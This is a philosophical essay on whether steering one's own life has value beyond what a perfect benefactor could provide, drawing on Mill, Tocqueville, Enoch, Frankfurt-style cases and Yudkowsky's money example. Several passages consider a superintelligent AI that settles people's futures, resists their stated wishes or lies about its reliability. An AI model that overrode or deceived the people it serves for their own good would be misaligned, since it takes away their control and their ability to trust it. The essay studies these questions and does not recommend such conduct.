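# Freedom to Shape One's Own Future as a Basic Value, Compared with Benevolent Outside Control

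## The question and the terms it needs

Self-direction means understanding one's situation and shaping one's future through one's own choices. Moral and political philosophers disagree about why it is valuable, and they disagree most sharply about cases when an outside power could give people better lives than they would make for themselves. A benevolent controller is an outside power that decides people's outcomes for their own good, such as a ruler, an expert, a god or a machine.

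Suppose a nurse in her thirties has two possible futures. In one she runs her own life. She takes a post she comes to regret, moves city once more than she should, saves too little, marries happily and ends up fairly content. In the other a benefactor picks her post, city and savings plan and arranges for her to meet people she will love. She has a longer and happier life, with closer friends and better work. The benefactor is perfect, meaning wholly kind, better informed than she is, and reliable. Does the arranged life lack anything that the self-run life has? If so, is that a loss in its own right or only a sign of some other loss?

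Real controllers, such as parents, experts and governments, misjudge the people in their care, and some abuse their power. These faults support strong objections to outside control, but the objections don't apply to a controller who is wise and honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism* points out that someone who opposes state interference because it nearly always does more harm than good still has to say what should happen in the rare cases where it would do more good, if we can identify them. Philosophers therefore imagine controllers without the usual faults, such as James Griffin's personal despot, to find out what objection remains.

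Some objection to benevolent control does seem to remain. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers people without forcing them, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Many people are uncomfortable even with well-meant nudges. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, the philosopher David Enoch (2023) argues that fear of abuse cannot be the whole explanation, because the discomfort persists when we assume there is no abuse. It also persists when the nudger knows better, and when the person agrees about what is good for her and is merely weak-willed. A sceptic can answer that we learned this discomfort under imperfect controllers and still feel it when asked to imagine a perfect one. The discomfort is therefore a reason to look for a missing value, but it does not show that there is one.

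We also need to specify what we mean when we stipulate that the arranged life is "better." If a person's good consists of things like health, income and long life, whether the benefactor improves her life is a matter of fact. If her good includes making her own decisions, as the encyclopedia's entry on paternalism notes it might, the answer depends partly on what we value. Calling the arranged life better overall would assume an answer to the question under dispute, so the fair comparison is with a life that is better in every respect except self-direction.

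### Kinds of value

A thing has instrumental value if it is good because of what it brings about, and final value if it is good for its own sake. The usual way to tell them apart is to keep asking why something is good. Perhaps it is good that the nurse chose her own job because she knows her own tastes and so found work that suits her, and that is good because she enjoys it. If the answers stop at enjoyment, the choosing was only a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) points out that if someone found a shorter route to the final good in such a chain, skipping some of the steps, the world would lose no value. A perfect benefactor could provide the enjoyment without the nurse's choosing, so if self-direction has only instrumental value, she loses nothing by handing it over.

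Many authors use the older term "intrinsic value" for what this report calls "final value". Christine Korsgaard argued in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) that the older term conflates two distinctions, one between valuing a thing as an end and valuing it as a means, and the other between value that comes from a thing's own internal properties and value that comes from its relations to other things. Her example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which people may value for its own sake because of the part it plays in their lives. The distinction matters here because self-direction can have final value even though it seems to be a relation between a person's choices and how her life turns out.

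A basic good has final value that does not derive from the value of any other good. Happiness is the standard example. Being basic requires more than having final value, since a thing can be good for its own sake merely because it contains other goods as parts. The encyclopedia's example is a whole made up of three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30. If values simply add, the whole is worth 60. But the pairs of goods are also parts of the whole, worth 30, 40 and 50, and counting them too would wrongly give 180.

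Any case for self-direction risks the same error. William Frankena's list of candidates for intrinsic value already includes knowledge, experiences of achievement, self-expression and freedom. If self-direction is a combination of these, adding it to the list counts the same goods twice. Those who call it basic must show that it has value beyond that of the other items.

In 1903, G. E. Moore proposed testing such claims by imagining the thing existing "in absolute isolation" and judging whether its existence would be good. He later put a similar challenge to hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good in itself. They must say that a world containing only pleasure is better than one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and beauty, which Moore thought absurd. Self-direction cannot exist in isolation, since it needs a person with a situation and a future, so the usable version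 of the test holds everything else equal. It compares two lives with the same happiness, health, friendships and knowledge, where the person directs one and the benefactor directs the other, and asks whether the difference still matters.

Moore gave a reason to be cautious about the result. He held that the value of a whole, which he called an organic unity, need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Awareness of a beautiful object may be worth a great deal, although the awareness alone and the object alone are worth little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* explains that Moore still counted pleasure in another person's pain as good, but concluded that the whole containing it is bad enough to outweigh that good. The value of self-direction might also depend on the rest of the life, adding a lot to one with tolerable prospects and nothing to one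 of unbroken misery. A single matched pair of lives can therefore show that self-direction matters in that pair, but not how much it matters everywhere, and finding no difference in one pair does not prove that self-direction never has final value.

### Autonomy and its neighbours

Autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own reasons and values, and self-direction is one part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements into competency conditions, which cover abilities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which require that the desires a person acts on be in some sense her own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes the most influential account of authenticity, developed by Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin. On their view, a desire is authentic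 if the person endorses it on reflection, so a smoker who wishes she did not want to smoke is not autonomous about smoking. Critics reply that outside influence may have produced the endorsement too. This objection is stronger when a benefactor is powerful enough to shape what people want.

Joel Feinberg pointed out that philosophers use the word "autonomy" in at least four ways. It can mean being able to govern oneself, actually governing oneself, an ideal for a person to live up to, or the rights she has over herself. A benefactor who made all of a person's decisions would stop her from governing herself but could leave the ability intact, since she could still reason as well as before.

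Free will, in the sense philosophers tie to moral responsibility, is one of three ideas that are easy to confuse with autonomy. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, points out that a person might be the author of her life story even if free will turned out to be an illusion. Someone might also choose, with full responsibility, to live much less autonomously, for example by joining a cult and following its leader's every rule.

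Absence of interference concerns whether anything stops a person from acting on her desires, whereas autonomy also concerns where those desires came from and whether she is guiding her life by them. Enoch counts a man's life as short on autonomy if he stumbles into a career and never considers whether he wants it, even if nobody interferes with him.

Having many options does not make a person autonomous either, because they may let someone else choose among them. Many theories do require a reasonable range of options as one of the outside conditions for an autonomous life. Philosophers dispute whether someone who has the right abilities and values but lacks such conditions is autonomous, or only capable of being so.

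### Living by one's values and having the final say

Enoch's division of autonomy into two values is the most useful one for thinking about a benefactor. The first value, non-alienation, is living in line with one's deep commitments, and the second, sovereignty, is having one's own choice settle a matter.

His example is a man who is deeply committed to his diet for the sake of his health and the people he loves. He gives in when faced with a fancy dessert. He has the final say, but eating the dessert goes against his commitments. Now suppose his son, who knows this weakness, takes the dessert away while the father protests. The father's life now fits his commitments better, but he has lost the final say.

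A perfect benefactor could treat the nurse as the son treats his father, but throughout her life. If she cares most about her patients, her children and playing the cello, the benefactor places her on a ward where she does the most good, keeps her evenings free and finds her a string quartet. Every arrangement follows from her own values, so her life is not alienated in Enoch's sense. But when she asks to leave the ward for a year and try something riskier, the benefactor refuses, correctly judging that she would regret it. Her life may be less alienated than any of ours, but she has almost no sovereignty. Whether she has lost anything that matters then depends on whether sovereignty is valuable in itself. Enoch believes it is, though he cites another philosopher, Valdman, who denies it.

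A subtler benefactor would never refuse her anything, but would arrange her surroundings so that she always happened to choose well. Enoch's work on nudging also applies to this case. He imagines a man who keeps kosher but finds bacon tempting, and a cafeteria owner who helps him by placing the bacon away from eye level. The man can still take the bacon, so he keeps the final say, and he acts on his commitments when he leaves it. Yet he still seems to lack full autonomy. Enoch argues that full autonomy requires a person to live by his values *because* he had the final say, much as an archer's full achievement is to hit the target because of his skill, not luck. The owner breaks that link, because any good explanation of the man's choice must include where the owner placed the bacon.

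The difficulty is the word "because". Every choice has many outside causes, such as the temperature of the room or a colleague's kind word that morning, and Enoch accepts that causation alone cannot distinguish these from a nudge. His account also doesn't settle which nudges are wrong. But it does identify something a benefactor could take away while leaving a person her values and her formal right to choose.

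Both benefactors practise paternalism, which means overriding or replacing a person's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions for it. The act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, the agent does it without that person's consent, and the agent does it only because they believe it will promote her welfare, interests or values. Consent can be missing even when nobody has refused, so a benefactor who works unseen can still be paternalistic. If the nurse had freely asked a benefactor to take over, the benefactor would not be paternalistic, but the nurse would still have stopped steering her own future.

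### The main positions and the controllers

Philosophers take four main positions on a life like the nurse's. Some hold that self-direction is a basic good, so the arranged life lacks something however happy it is. Others say that it is one part of a good life and that enough happiness or safety can outweigh it. They can still call it basic, since a good can be valuable in itself and have little weight. A third group thinks self-direction is valuable only for what it leads to, a view that draws on arguments like Mill's case against a good despot. A fourth group holds that it is a right and not a good, so a benefactor who takes over wrongs the nurse even if her life goes no worse.

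The view that self-direction is valuable only as a means starts from a fair doubt about why a person's self-government should be valuable in itself when she uses it to harm herself. Supporters of this view can disagree about what self-direction is a means to. *The Euthyphro Dilemma, Assisted Dying, and a Virtue Ethics Approach to Autonomy*, a 2026 article, denies that autonomy is a good in itself and derives its value from human agency, meaning people's power to make a difference to the world. A benefactor who settled everything would take away that power too. Only those who trace the value of self-direction to goods the benefactor can supply, such as happiness or health, can say that the nurse loses nothing.

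The claim about rights needs a different kind of argument. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes it as an appeal to a right of autonomy that paternalism violates whether or not the consequences are bad overall. Comparing how well two lives go could not confirm or refute this claim, because one person can wrong another without making her life worse.

These positions can be tested against three kinds of controller: God, foreign rulers and a superintelligence. God, as theists usually describe him, is perfectly good and knows everything, so he fits the stipulation of perfection best. Foreign rulers fit it worst. They also govern a whole people, which raises the issue of collective self-determination, where a people, or humanity as a whole, shapes its own institutions and future. The ancient Greeks first applied the word "autonomy" to self-governing cities, and its common use for persons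 dates from the Enlightenment. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might come closer to perfection than any foreign ruler has, and it could control both individual lives and the common future. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) concludes that if humans shared the world with virtuous AIs of very great ability, whether we went on flourishing "would not be entirely up to us". *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the narrower question of when an AI may, for the sake of a person's longer-term flourishing, resist what she says she wants.

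## What it takes to steer one's own future

To steer her own future, a person needs to know roughly what her choices will lead to (understanding). Her choices must also make a difference to what happens (dependence), and other agents must not have arranged for the same outcome to happen whatever she was inclined to do (room). In ordinary life these conditions are usually present or absent together, so we can tell them apart by looking for cases that lack only one.

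### Understanding, dependence and room

Suppose the nurse picks her next post by drawing one of ten sealed envelopes. Each commits her to a different job for ten years, and nobody has arranged which one she will draw. Her future depends heavily on which envelope she takes, and she has room to take any of them, but she can't aim at a particular future because she doesn't understand which envelope leads to which job.

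A person can steer her own future without understanding it completely. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *Free to Optimize*, an essay on what kinds of help a powerful AI should give people, asks only that a person grasp some of the relation between her actions and their consequences. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, similarly assumes that Artemis, an imagined autonomous agent, is competent at learning what her options are and what might follow from them. Arguably, a person can be autonomous even when she acts on false beliefs. Someone who campaigns for a law that has the opposite effect from the one she hoped for has still directed her own campaign. But she hasn't steered the result. Because self-direction includes shaping one's future, it requires more true beliefs than making one's own decisions does.

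An outcome depends counterfactually on a choice if a different choice would have led to a different outcome. In an example from *The Inevitable* (Fischer and Ravizza, 1992), Joan sees a missile heading for Washington. She can deflect it towards a less crowded part of the city, but she can't stop it from hitting the city. A person can therefore control some features of an outcome, such as which district is hit, without controlling others, such as whether Washington is hit. Joan understands the situation, but nothing she can do would save the city. Someone else launched the missile, but she would be no more able to save the city from a meteor, so her problem isn't that another person has chosen for her.

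Room is harder to isolate. Blomberg, writing on moral responsibility, describes a man called Omar who hears that Mouzone murdered the person he loved. Omar freely decides on revenge and shoots Mouzone dead, as a third man, Stringer, predicted. Blomberg argues that Stringer can be fully to blame for the killing, although Anglo-American criminal law would treat Omar's free act as breaking the connection between Stringer and the death. Suppose that what Omar heard was true, and that Mouzone would have lived if Omar had spared him. Then Omar had both understanding and dependence. Suppose also that Stringer had other men with grudges available, and would have used one of them if he had expected Omar to forgive. Mouzone's death still depended on Omar's decision that day, but Stringer had already settled on the death and would have arranged it whatever sort of man Omar was.

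A perfect benefactor could treat the nurse in the same way for kinder reasons. It knows that a call from an old friend on Sunday will lead her to apply for a post in Leeds, so it arranges the call. She could still decline to apply, but if she had been someone who would decline, the benefactor would have arranged something else. We test for dependence by holding the past fixed and changing her choice, whereas we test for room by asking what would have happened if she had been inclined to choose differently early enough for others to foresee it.

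People reduce each other's control over their own decisions in small ways all the time. Enoch imagines someone who knows that his partner gives way more easily after a good meal, so he waits until after dinner to bring up their holiday. Enoch asks anyone who sees nothing wrong with this to imagine a relationship in which almost every exchange goes that way.

### Help and its two dangers

Yudkowsky describes steering as squeezing the future towards the outcomes one prefers. A helper squeezes the same future in roughly the same direction. Even welcome help can therefore compete with self-direction, because the helper may settle things that the person would otherwise have settled herself.

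Human helpers rarely determine much of a person's future. They don't know all the ways her actions could affect her life, and they can't make use of all the ones they do know, so they leave her room to shape it herself. Parents are the nearest thing we have to helpers of much greater intelligence, and even they can't predict the future or manage their children in fine detail. A helper far more intelligent than any parent might leave a person no room to shape her own life.

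Yudkowsky identifies two dangers in help. It may be so strong that a good outcome no longer depends on the person's own choices, and people may trust it so much that they stop using their own strength. He illustrates the second with the child of very rich parents, who has a hundred-million-dollar trust fund and still has plenty she could do, but may not have enough reason to do it. He adds that not every overhelped child turns out this way, because temperament matters as well as upbringing.

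The two dangers can occur separately. A student may study hard for an exam without knowing that her father has bribed the examiner. Her effort no longer affects her grade. Another student may stop studying and fail because she wrongly believes that her father has paid a bribe, when her grade still depends on her work.

A remedy that keeps people trying may therefore fail to restore the link between their efforts and what happens to them. Yudkowsky considers having the helper hide how reliable it is by threatening to let people fail and then rescuing them anyway. He thinks this worked badly for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US central bank, though a superintelligence might be a better liar. Even if the lie kept people trying, it would not make their efforts affect the outcome, and he argues that people may want to actually steer their future, not merely believe that they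 do. He also considers altering people so that they don't relax when they expect help, but would prefer to change their surroundings first.

How much dependable help reduces people's effort is a psychological question. One commenter on *Free to Optimize* predicted that they would lose all motivation to work if they learned that someone had made the world easier, but this is only one person's guess about themselves. Whether help breaks the link between people's choices and what happens to them depends on how the helper behaves, so we can work it out from a description of that behavior.

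### The money example

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI forecasts that you will earn $999,750 on your own. Its goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250, and you earn the rest as you would have anyway. Whether the AI contributed a trivial amount or settled your total depends on what it would have done if you hadn't worked. The table compares four helpers, assuming that each sticks to its rule whatever you do.

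| The helper's rule | Your total if you work | Your total if you do nothing | What your work adds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Give $250 | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |
| Top up to at least $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Give $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |
| Bring the total to exactly $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $0 |

Suppose you can earn $999,750 by working, and a helper will top up your total to $1,000,000 whether or not you work. If you work, this helper gives you $250, the same as a helper who gives a fixed $250. If you don't work, this helper gives you $1,000,000, the same as a helper who gives a fixed $1,000,000. In each case, your bank statement would look the same with either helper. Yet working leaves you $999,750 better off if the gift is fixed, and no better off if the total is guaranteed.

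The size of a gift is also a poor guide to how much control it takes away. A flat gift of $1,000,000 leaves more up to you than $250 from a helper who would have made up any shortfall. One speaker in the essay says the more generous AI "helped you more, but it constrained your destiny less".

How much your earnings affect your total depends on whether the helper gives a fixed amount, guarantees a minimum, or enforces an exact total. If you earn *e* and receive a fixed gift *g*, your total is *e* + *g*, so every extra dollar you earn is an extra dollar you have. With the top-up, your total is *e* or $1,000,000, whichever is larger, so your earnings affect it only once they pass a million. If you earned $1,500,000, the topping-up helper would give you nothing and you would keep everything you earned. A helper determined to bring you to exactly $1,999,750 would have to take money away from you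 if you earned more. Like the top-up, a safety net makes your total independent of your earnings only below the guaranteed level, and someone who lives well above that level may never notice it.

### Has the helper already chosen?

Yudkowsky presents two views of the top-up in a dialogue. One is that you made 99.975% of the money and the AI made 0.025%. The other is that your attempt to steer was an illusion, because you would have had $1,000,000 even if you had done nothing.

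Defenders of the dependence view argue that determinism alone doesn't take your decisions away from you. You are part of physics, so even if physics is deterministic, your future is settled partly through your deciding. They therefore reject the objection that an AI makes no difference because your future was already settled. An AI that looks over the alternatives and picks one before you get the chance would, on their view, take the decision away from you.

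A better reply for the defender of the share view is that the AI hands over $250 and then leaves. If you stop working at that point, nobody gives you the rest of the million, so your future does seem to depend on your work.

The answer to this draws on Newcomb's problem, in which a being that predicts choices very accurately offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. "One-boxers" take only the closed box. They treat its contents as depending on their decision, even though the predictor has already filled it or left it empty. By the same reasoning, if you had decided to idle, the AI would have foreseen this and given you the full $1,000,000.

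Many philosophers would reject this step. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a published referee's report, criticises the theory of such decisions that Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares. But the money example needs the step only if the AI pays in advance, based on a forecast. If it waits until the end of the year and then makes up whatever you lack, ordinary cause and effect guarantees that you end up with the million. When the AI pays in advance, each view is right about one part of steering. You have dependence, because idling after you received the $250 would leave you poor, but you lack room, because the AI would have paid more to someone it expected to idle.

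Another objection, from a commenter on *Free to Optimize*, is that even under the top-up, your future depends strongly on what you do. If you pursue wealth, the AI gives you a little money and you then earn a fortune, whereas if you do nothing, it gives you a fortune and you stay idle. The AI has guaranteed only the amount of money in these very different lives. The objection is correct, and it limits what the example can show. An AI that guarantees only your bank balance leaves the rest of your life to you, but a benefactor who cares about your whole life has reason to see to your career and friendships as well.

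### Judging a helper by what it would have done

Defenders of the share view can also ask you to imagine two AIs that each give you $1,000,000. One gives everybody that sum, and the other chose it to bring your total to exactly $1,999,750. You end up with the same total either way. If you object only to the second AI, you seem to be judging helpers by the details of their private reasoning, and it is hard to see how a well-meaning helper could satisfy you.

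Yudkowsky has the other speaker accept this. Someone trying to cure cancer wouldn't care who found the cure or how, but people do care how good outcomes in their own lives come about. If they don't want an outside agent to steer them too tightly, a helper should respect that preference even when it concerns the helper's own reasoning. The speaker adds that reasoning affects behaviour, since an AI that wasn't aiming at a target would be unlikely to have handed over exactly $250.

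Two commenters gave a simpler answer. One suggested that your control depends on how the AI would have acted if you had worked more or less hard. The other proposed checking whether different actions on your part would have led to correspondingly different outcomes. On this account, the AI with the target leaves you less control because it would have made up any shortfall. If both AIs would have responded identically to every level of effort, they leave you equally in control, whatever their reasoning.

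This is an improvement because it places a requirement on a helper's behaviour instead of its thoughts. A helper could announce in advance how it will respond to what people do, and others could check that it responds that way. The form of help Yudkowsky favours, a world with better and more stable rules, would meet this requirement.

The test has to cover the effort a helper *expects* as well as the effort it sees. Suppose an AI promises you a flat sum and never adjusts it, but chose the sum by forecasting how hard you would work. Your total still depends on your work, since every dollar you earn is an extra dollar. But if the AI would have promised more to someone lazier, it has still steered you towards a total of its choosing. Another commenter warned that we can't judge such cases just by changing a person's decision and running events forward, because a good predictor would have foreseen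 the new decision and already acted differently.

### Frankfurt's intervener

The helper who tops you up closely resembles a character from the literature on moral responsibility. Most philosophers once accepted that a person is responsible for what he did only if he could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, rejected this principle with a story about two men, Black and Jones. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and intervenes only if Jones is going to decide against Black's wishes. In that case, Black will make him decide and act as Black wants, using a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain. Black might be able to predict the decision because Jones's face always twitches before one choice and never before the other.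 Jones then decides, for his own reasons, to do what Black wants.

Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt argues that he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. Black's readiness to step in played no part in what Jones did, and Jones would have acted the same way without him. Frankfurt prepares for this argument by describing two men who each decide to do something and then receive a terrible threat ordering them to do it. One panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone. The other would have given in to the threat, but acts on his original decision. Neither could resist the threat, but only the second man is responsible for his act, because responsibility depends on what moved each man to act.

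Frankfurt's argument is about responsibility, and he doesn't claim that Jones has control. He says of Jones, "What action he performs is not up to him." It is in a way up to Jones only whether he performs it on his own or because of Black. Fischer (1982) draws the contrast more sharply in *Responsibility and Control*. In his version, Black is a neurosurgeon whose device will make Jones vote for Reagan if Jones leans towards Carter, but Jones votes for Reagan unprompted. Fischer compares him with a man whose every decision a neurologist induces, and writes that "you can be in charge without being in control". Neither man controls how he acts, but Jones's vote is his own in a way that the other man's decisions are not.

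Critics have looked for some control that Jones keeps, and point out that he could at least have twitched. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains this "flicker" objection and Frankfurt's response that such a sign is at most a precursor of a decision and has no moral significance of its own. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that if the device had acted, a different event of voting would have occurred, so Jones could have avoided the one that did occur. Fischer replies that the possibility of something different happening is not an ability to do something different deliberately. This exchange may not settle the question of responsibility, but Fischer's reply is convincing about steering, because Jones can't use a twitch to vote for Carter.

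Frankfurt's story is about actions, while a benefactor is mostly interested in outcomes. Van Inwagen thinks the story's lesson doesn't carry over to outcomes, even for responsibility. Fischer (1998), in *Reply to van Inwagen*, quotes van Inwagen's "no-matter-what principle". On this principle, it seems Alice cannot be responsible for something that would have been the case no matter what free choices she had made. Van Inwagen holds that Frankfurt's examples don't make the principle any less attractive.

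Fischer and Ravizza disagree, and compare Joan and the missile with a man called Sam. Sam shoots the mayor for his own reasons. His friend Jack has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that would have made him do it if he had wavered. Sam couldn't have prevented the mayor's death, just as Joan couldn't have kept the missile away from Washington. Yet Sam seems responsible for the death, while Joan doesn't seem responsible for the bombing. To explain the difference, they keep the process that actually led to the outcome, leave out any unused backup, and ask whether acting differently would have changed the outcome. The mayor would have lived if Sam hadn't pulled the trigger and Jack had stayed out of it, but the missile would have hit the city whatever Joan did.

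If they are right, you can be responsible for an outcome that was guaranteed whatever you did, but you still don't control it. Their test leaves out Jack's device, which ensured that the mayor would die whatever Sam decided. Similarly, if we ignore the AI's readiness to top you up, your work explains almost all of the million, and you deserve the credit for earning it. But because the AI was ready to make up any shortfall, your work did not determine whether you would have a million.

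The topping-up AI is like a harness that would carry a tightrope walker to the far side whenever she slipped. If she walks the whole way, the crossing is still her achievement, but whether she arrives was never up to her. A net also lets her cross by her own skill, but if she slipped it would save her life without getting her across. Perhaps credit for the crossing is all she should want, in which case she can be content with the harness. But if she also wants a say in how things turn out, she has lost something.

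Fischer has since written that philosophers dispute every step of the argument from Frankfurt's cases, and that some journals have decided to publish no more articles on it. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, argues that the cases are incoherent, because nothing could cause a person to perform an action that she cannot avoid performing. If Alvarez is right, Black is impossible, but the topping-up AI is still possible, because it can pay you the difference without making you do anything.

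Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend their benevolent version of Black, the "God Machine", in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*. This computer would predict people's decisions and prevent decisions to commit atrocities. They argue that it would leave us with extensive freedom, and that preventing harm to victims justifies the restriction. John Harris, whose criticisms they were answering, objects in *Moral Blindness* that being good means choosing for reasons not to do wrong, not merely happening to do no evil. Even if he is right about goodness, their claim about freedom is plausible, because the machine would prevent only a small class of acts. It would not stop the nurse from choosing her work, marrying badly or wasting her savings. But a benefactor who wanted the best possible life for her would have a reason to intervene in each of those choices.

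## What people gain in practice from running their own affairs

A benefactor who ran the nurse's whole life would take away much that people ordinarily gain from running their own affairs. Defenders of self-direction claim that people know better than outsiders what is good for them, that people who govern themselves can find and correct their mistakes, and that making decisions develops abilities they would otherwise lack. These claims give self-direction instrumental value, so critics can reply to each that a perfect benefactor could provide the same benefit in another way. That reply may work against only some of the claims, since a ruler could know exactly what was good for people and still leave them helpless.

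### Knowing one's own good

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version of all three claims. In *On Liberty* (1859), he treats other people's customs as evidence about how to live, but gives reasons not to trust that evidence completely. Other people's experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misread it. Even if they read it correctly, their customs may not suit a particular person, because customs fit ordinary circumstances and characters, and hers may be unusual. For example, buying a house early is good advice for most people in their thirties, but bad advice for a nurse who will want to move twice in five years. In a later chapter, Mill adds that even an ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can.

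A ruler needs to pay attention as well as have knowledge. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill calls each person the only safe guardian of his own rights and interests, and his argument doesn't depend on rulers being selfish. British working people had almost no direct share in government when he wrote, but he thought the governing classes meant them well and were, if anything, too generous with their help. Yet he doubted that members of Parliament ever looked at a question from a working man's point of view. Nearly all the leading members took it for granted that the employers were right about strikes. Mill says Parliament ignored the workers' view, which was sometimes just as near the truth, though he doesn't claim the workers were usually right.

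This is a good argument for giving people a voice, but it doesn't show that they should have the final say. Even if the nurse knows her own tastes best, a ruler could ask her about them and then decide. Mill would answer that asking is not enough, because people's interests are secure only when they are able and disposed to stand up for them. His argument is about power, and it applies to any ruler who might stop listening.

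People also misjudge their own good, as Enoch's dieter does when the dessert arrives. The philosopher Sarah Conly argues for paternalism on the grounds that they do so regularly. The claim that people are the best judges of their own good is therefore at most a generalisation. It is more plausible about whom to marry than about how much to save for a pension, where an actuary may know more than the saver.

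The claim that the nurse is the best judge of her own good fails against a perfect benefactor, who by stipulation knows her better than she knows herself. A defender could answer that some facts about her good don't exist until she has chosen. Teaching and research might have suited her equally well, and whichever she took up would have become the right career because she had made it her own. That may be true, but then the defender is no longer arguing that she is the best judge. Before she chose, there was no fact for her to judge, and her choice matters because it helped make the career good for her.

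### Finding and correcting mistakes

*On Liberty* defends "different experiments of living" on the same grounds as free discussion. Nobody yet knows which ways of life are best, and most common opinions are only half true, so people have to try things and compare the results. Mill accepts that few people ever start a practice worth copying, but he thinks those few can flourish only in a general atmosphere of freedom, and that everyone else benefits from what they discover. If the nurse takes a risky year away from the ward and it goes badly, she suffers most of the harm, but her colleagues also learn something from it.

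A ruler could produce variety without giving anyone a choice, by assigning people to different ways of life and recording how they got on. This might even reveal mistakes better than self-rule does, since people who volunteer for an unusual life tend to differ from those who don't. But mistakes also have to be corrected. Someone who runs her own life can leave a bad job as soon as she sees it is bad, whereas someone in an assigned job has to convince the ruler first.

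Mill supports his claim that free communities do better by comparing the Greek cities with the Persian provinces, the Italian republics with the feudal monarchies, and England with pre-revolutionary France. He thought it undeniable that the free states were more prosperous. The comparison is weak by modern standards because he chose the pairs himself, the countries differed in trade and geography as well as in government, and prosperity may have helped bring about freedom. He also admits that the free states gave freedom to only some of their people.

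Mill's wording limits the argument further. He says different experiments of living are useful "while mankind are imperfect", and diversity is good until people can recognise all sides of the truth much better than they do now. A perfect benefactor already recognises them. If the benefactor knows how the nurse's year away would turn out, neither she nor her colleagues need the experiment.

Part of the argument still holds even if we assume the benefactor is reliable, because the people in its care may not be able to tell that it is. Passengers have good reason to want a second pilot even on a flight where the first makes no mistakes, because they can't know that beforehand. Similarly, people who can't verify that their benefactor is perfect have reason to keep the power to overrule it, though they would lose that reason if they had proof.

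### An all-seeing ruler and a passive people

Mill intends his argument about the development of people's abilities to hold even against an excellent ruler. He starts from a saying common in his day, that despotism would be the best form of government if we could be sure of a good despot. He grants the despot good laws, fair courts, light taxes and the ablest officials. He notes that this is a large concession, since the ruler would need detailed knowledge of every branch of government in every district and would have only twenty-four hours a day to attend to it all. He then assumes the despot can manage even this, which makes him close to a perfect benefactor.

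Mill writes that we would then have one superhuman mind "managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". The people would be passive because very few of us take the trouble to think about practical matters when our thinking can have no effect. Some scholars would still study science, officials would learn the rules of administration, and families would have to run their households. But most people would understand public affairs only as well as someone who has never held a tool understands carpentry.

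Mill expects the feelings of people under a good despot to shrink as well. "The food of feeling is action," he writes, and someone who has nothing to do for his country will stop caring about it. People would turn to money and private amusements, and within a few generations the nation would decline, perhaps until a more vigorous neighbour conquered it. Mill concludes that in an advanced country a good despot does more harm than a bad one. He thinks the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans with too little spirit to rebel against Tiberius.

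Mill considers two ways the despot could avoid this. The despot could hold his power in reserve, allow a free press and elected councils, and let people govern themselves most of the time. But a majority would eventually oppose him. If he gave way, he would become a constitutional king, and if he didn't, he would have to crush the opposition or enter a struggle he would eventually lose. Alternatively, he could educate the people, but any education that makes them more than machines will lead them to demand control of their own actions, as the French philosophers did after the Jesuits taught them. Mill does accept a temporary dictator who uses his power to remove obstacles to freedom, and he makes a wider exception for colonised peoples whom he considers unready to rule themselves.

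Mill's claim that the very idea of absolute power implies a passive people is weaker than it looks. Absolute power implies only that the people's opinions decide nothing. Whether they will stop forming opinions is a question of psychology, and football supporters, for example, hold detailed views about team selection although they have no prospect of picking the team. Mill's warning about conquest doesn't apply to a perfect benefactor, who would defend the country. He also repeats a prejudice of his time when he illustrates decline with the supposed stagnation of "Oriental" peoples. Without these claims, his argument is a prediction that people who decide nothing will become less capable and care less.

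Mill's despot also leaves people their private lives, whereas the nurse's benefactor takes over her work, home and savings. Two decades before Mill, the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville described this more intimate kind of power in *Democracy in America*. He imagines equal and isolated citizens under a protective government that is "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It provides for their security, arranges their pleasures, directs their industry and divides up their inheritances, until all that remains is to spare them "all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living". Tocqueville says this power would be like a parent's if it prepared people for adulthood, but the government tries to keep them children.

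Tocqueville is inclined to think that, if he had to choose, freedom is more necessary in small matters than in great ones. A rare command on an important matter burdens a few people for a short time, but control over minor matters affects everyone every day, and he thinks it gradually wears people down until they stop using their own will. Electing the government would not protect them, because voting every few years is too little practice, and people who have lost the habit of governing themselves will choose their rulers badly. If he is right, a benefactor who planned the nurse's meals, journeys and evenings might weaken her more than one who only chose her career.

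### Inheritances, nursing homes and AI assistance

Tocqueville and Mill both made predictions about what happens to people when others take over their effort or decisions. Researchers can't study life under a perfect benefactor, but they have studied smaller changes of the same general kind.

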